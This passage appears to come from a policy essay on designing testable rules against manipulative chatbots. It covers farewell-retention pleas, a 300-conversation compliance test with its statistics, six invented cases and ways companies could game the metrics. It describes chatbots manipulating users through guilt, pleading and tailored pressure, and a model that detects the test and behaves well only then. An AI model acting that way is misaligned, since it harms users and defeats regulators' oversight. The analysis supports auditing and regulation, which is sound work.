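Web accessibility standards already require some protection of this kind. When people make a legal or financial commitment or delete their data, the site must check their entries for mistakes, give them a chance to confirm, or let them reverse the action. The Government of Japan's *Implementation Checklist* shows how inspectors record compliance. One accepted technique is to state how long people have to change or cancel a request. An undo period protects people without adding a step beforehand, so it is often better than a confirmation, though it can't help when the action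 is irreversible.

For conversations, *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (2026) defines a "frictive intervention" as an intentional message that "temporarily resists immediate task completion" to reduce a risk. Examples include asking for a missing detail, questioning a false assumption and refusing a dangerous request. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on the purpose of the message, and the same question, such as "Are you sure you want to go?", could be a safeguard or a plea to stay.

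An inspector can use outward signs to judge whether an extra step protects the user or the company's revenue. A protective step should name a specific risk, such as losing files permanently, and end once the user has answered. The inspector can also check whether the company adds similar steps when they cost it money. A shop that asks "are you sure?" before every cancellation but never before a large purchase is probably protecting its revenue.

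Too many safeguards can defeat their purpose. Busch and Fletcher warn that people who face too many choices get tired and then decide hastily or put off the decision.

### How a compliance test could run

Suppose a standard allows a companion app to make a retention attempt after no more than 1% of goodbyes. A test could work like this:

1. The regulator writes scripts in which different kinds of user chat and then say goodbye, and keeps some of them secret.
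2. Testers run 300 conversations through the public app, each from a new account, choosing scripts at random.
3. Software saves every message, screen and delay, and checks whether the conversation ended.
4. People review every reply the software flags, and a random sample of the rest.
5. The regulator compares the number of violations with the limit.

An AI agent could do much of the recording. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) describes agents that go through a website's whole process for requesting personal data. A valid audit needs evidence that a person can verify independently, such as page addresses and the text on screen.

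If the testers find no violations, the true rate could still be above zero. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean conversations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

- (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of conversations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 conversations as the minimum for a 1% limit. The wellness app Flourish used no manipulative tactics in the 200 goodbyes De Freitas and colleagues studied, so the upper bound on its manipulation rate is about 1.5%.

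A pass mark of zero violations is strict, as the chances of passing show:

| True rate of violations | Chance of a clean result in 300 conversations |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

An app with a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail about a quarter of the time. If the regulator ran 473 conversations and allowed one violation, an app with a true rate of 1% would be as unlikely to pass as before, but the app at 0.1% would pass about 92% of the time. That improvement seems worth the extra 173 conversations.

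Kaur finds that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The five companion apps that used clingy farewells in the farewell audit did so often enough that 300 conversations would easily catch any of them. Ruling out a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would require about 300,000 conversations.

### What breaks the calculation

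The 1% bound assumes that the conversations are independent. If the testers used 30 scripts ten times each, and the app answered each script the same way every time, they would have only 30 independent observations. A clean result would then put the upper bound at 9.5%.

Personalisation causes a similar problem. Suppose the 300 conversations cover ten kinds of user, including a recently bereaved one. The app could treat the other nine well and plead only with the bereaved user, for whom the testers have only 30 conversations. They would need about 300 for each kind of user, or 3,000 in total, to set a 1% bound for every group. New accounts also have no history, so this test can't show how a companion treats someone who has used it for a year.

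Mistakes by the software judge also weaken the result. If it finds only a third of violations, a clean result puts the upper bound on the violation rate at about 3%. Checking a sample of unflagged replies helps to estimate how many violations it misses.

An update can make the result obsolete. A certificate should therefore identify the version and the company's private instructions that were tested, and lapse when either changes substantially. Repeating all 300 conversations after every small change would be expensive, so a company might run a shorter test for minor updates and the full one for major ones.

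The most serious problem is a model that detects the test. If it behaves well because it has detected a scripted goodbye, all 300 results have the same cause, and Kaur argues that running more conversations can add only limited information. Kaur also requires test inputs that represent real use, and evidence that good behaviour extends beyond the test items. A regulator could check both by reviewing a random sample of real goodbyes with personal details removed. If the test found no violations in 300 conversations but the real sample contained 12, the test would be a poor guide to how the app treats its users.

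### Six cases

The table applies three tests to six invented cases: a limit on steps, an effect test and a test of the company's intent.

| Case | Step count | Effect test | Intent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot cancels a subscription at once, then says it feels abandoned | Passes | Passes, unless guilt makes people rejoin | Fails if the company wrote the message to win people back |
| A companion gives a distressed user a crisis line's number after they say goodbye | Fails if the limit is zero extra messages | Fails on time spent in the chat; passes on whether people get help | Passes |
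| An agent asks for confirmation before deleting an account | Fails under a rule of least effort | Passes if it mainly prevents mistakes | Passes |
| A chatbot tailors a sales pitch to a customer's insecurities without adding a step | Passes | Fails if the test includes the people it works on | Fails if the company asked for it |
| An agent ranks hotels by commission and doesn't disclose this | Passes | Fails if the commission changes what people book | Fails if the company chose the ranking |
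| A companion learns in training to plead with users, though nobody designed this | Passes, unless users must answer | Fails if people stay longer | Passes until the company finds out |

Counting steps would prohibit something useful in two cases, the crisis referral and the confirmation. A goodbye from a distressed person may be a warning sign, and a companion chatbot that only answers "bye!" could miss it. But an exemption for concern would tempt companies to have their chatbots express concern to every user who tries to leave. An inspector can test for this by sending cheerful goodbyes as well as distressed ones. If the cheerful user also gets "before you go, are you all right?", the message is probably a retention attempt. A genuine referral can give a crisis line number in one message and let the user leave without answering.

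An effect test for the deletion has to distinguish people who were about to delete their account by mistake from people who wanted to delete it. Suppose 100 people back out when the agent asks them to confirm. If 90 of them delete the account within a week, the step mostly delayed them. If only five do, it probably saved many people from an error, although a frightening message could produce the same result. The survey that Busch and Fletcher recommend could help distinguish these explanations.

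A guilt-inducing message shown after an instant cancellation can't obstruct the cancellation, because the subscription has already ended. Whether the message should be illegal depends on whether making someone feel bad counts as harm, and Busch and Fletcher want lawmakers to be clearer about emotional harm. Banning guilt-laden wording directly, as the EU has proposed for refusals, seems simpler than proving that anyone rejoined because of it, and customers would lose nothing useful.

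Tailored persuasion is harder to catch. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes the threat as coming from the chatbot's owner, with the harm reaching customers "through fluent advice". If a pitch makes 5% of customers 20 percentage points more likely to buy and has no effect on anyone else, the overall purchase rate rises by only one percentage point, so the effect is easy to miss in an average. Busch and Fletcher suggest that lawmakers could ban personalisation based on emotional state. An inspector could enforce such a ban partly by checking what data the company gives the chatbot, but the chatbot can also infer a person's mood from their messages.

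In the hotel case, the effect and intent tests can give different results when the hotels are equally good and cost the same, because the traveller loses nothing but the company has still hidden its reason for the recommendation. A simple disclosure rule would cover this case without a debate about harm.

The companion chatbot that learned to plead passes the intent test at first, but once the company has read the results of a compliance test, it can't plausibly claim ignorance. If the company then keeps the behaviour, a regulator has evidence that the company knew about it and doesn't have to establish what the model intended.

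### Meeting the metric without helping the user

A company could respond to a limit on farewell pleas by pressuring users at other times. The companion might promise a surprise for tomorrow before the user says goodbye, or send a sad notification an hour after they leave. A test that starts at the goodbye and ends when the chat closes would miss both. Testers could leave the app installed for a week and count the notifications, though this would slow down every test.

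A company could also exploit the test itself by training its chatbot to answer the usual farewells politely, or by retaking the test until it passes. An app with a true violation rate of 1% has only a 4.9% chance of a clean result on each attempt, but about a 40% chance of at least one clean result in ten attempts. Regulators should therefore count every attempt or require a documented change before a retest.

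Companies can also treat a limit as permission. If a standard allowed one retention offer per cancellation, companies that currently make none might add one. Banning all offers would avoid this, but some customers welcome a discount. One compromise is to let the chatbot mention a cheaper plan in the message that confirms the cancellation, so that customers don't have to refuse it before they can leave.

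Wang expects some providers to reset a session to avoid its limits, and compares this with the contest between advertisers and ad blockers. Busch and Fletcher favour broader use of clauses that prohibit companies from undermining a legal right through design. Article 29 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act is one such clause, and would give a regulator grounds to act against the sad notification even if no metric counted it.

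Some companies may follow a metric in good faith and still miss its purpose. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) discuss the criticism that people who complete a checklist may assume they have met the ethical requirement behind it. In their own training, they try to prevent this by having groups debate which problems are serious. A regulator could similarly require companies to report one harmful pattern they found that the standard didn't cover.

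### A layered rule

Combining the three tests would deal with many of these problems. A layered rule might contain:

- Countable minimums for every company. A chatbot would carry out a request to leave after at most one confirmation, would not repeat an offer the user had refused, and would disclose payments that could influence its recommendations. Protective steps would be exempt if they contained no sales offer or plea.
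- Effect tests for large companies, with results that regulators could inspect.
- Higher penalties for companies that intended to manipulate people, or knew that a design did so and kept it.

Busch and Fletcher make proposals that support the first two layers. They also observe that regulators rarely impose heavy fines for honest mistakes, which fits with using intent to set penalties.

Effect tests require many customers, which is a good reason to reserve them for large companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 20% to 25% in the share of people who stay after trying to cancel, a company would need about 1,100 customers for each version of its chatbot. A large service might have that many cancellation attempts in a day, but a small one might need a year. Detecting a one-point increase would take about 26,000 customers per version.

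A test for conversations could take part of its design from Poonsiriwong and colleagues' Paris-trip experiment. The researchers had the chatbot apply pressure at fixed turns but let the model generate the wording. They also included neutral decisions so that participants would not learn to expect a trick before every choice. A regulator would need to add a comparison group whose chatbot applied no pressure.

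The layered rule would allow the crisis referral and the deletion prompt, and it could cover the pleading that nobody designed, because it doesn't require proof of intent. Both the disclosure requirement and the swap test would catch the undisclosed commission. The rule would be less effective against the tailored sales pitch, because a small average effect could hide serious pressure on a few people. Testing vulnerable groups separately would help, but the company or regulator would first have to guess which groups to test.

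The layers can also conflict, since a company might meet every countable minimum but fail an effect test. If meeting the minimums gave complete protection from enforcement, companies would have little reason to look for other harms. If it gave none, a company could follow the published rules exactly and still face a large fine. A reasonable compromise would be to order such a company to change the design, and to fine it only if it refused or had already known about the problem.

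A testable standard would still miss some manipulation. Counting wouldn't catch an omission like the one WhatsApp's hidden instructions called for. A companion could also say goodbye politely every time and still foster dependence over months, which a 15-minute test wouldn't detect. Valente's questionnaire about human relationships is an attempt to measure that harm. But lonely people may be more likely to use a companion, so a low score wouldn't show that the companion had caused their isolation. To show that, a regulator would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who didn't use one.
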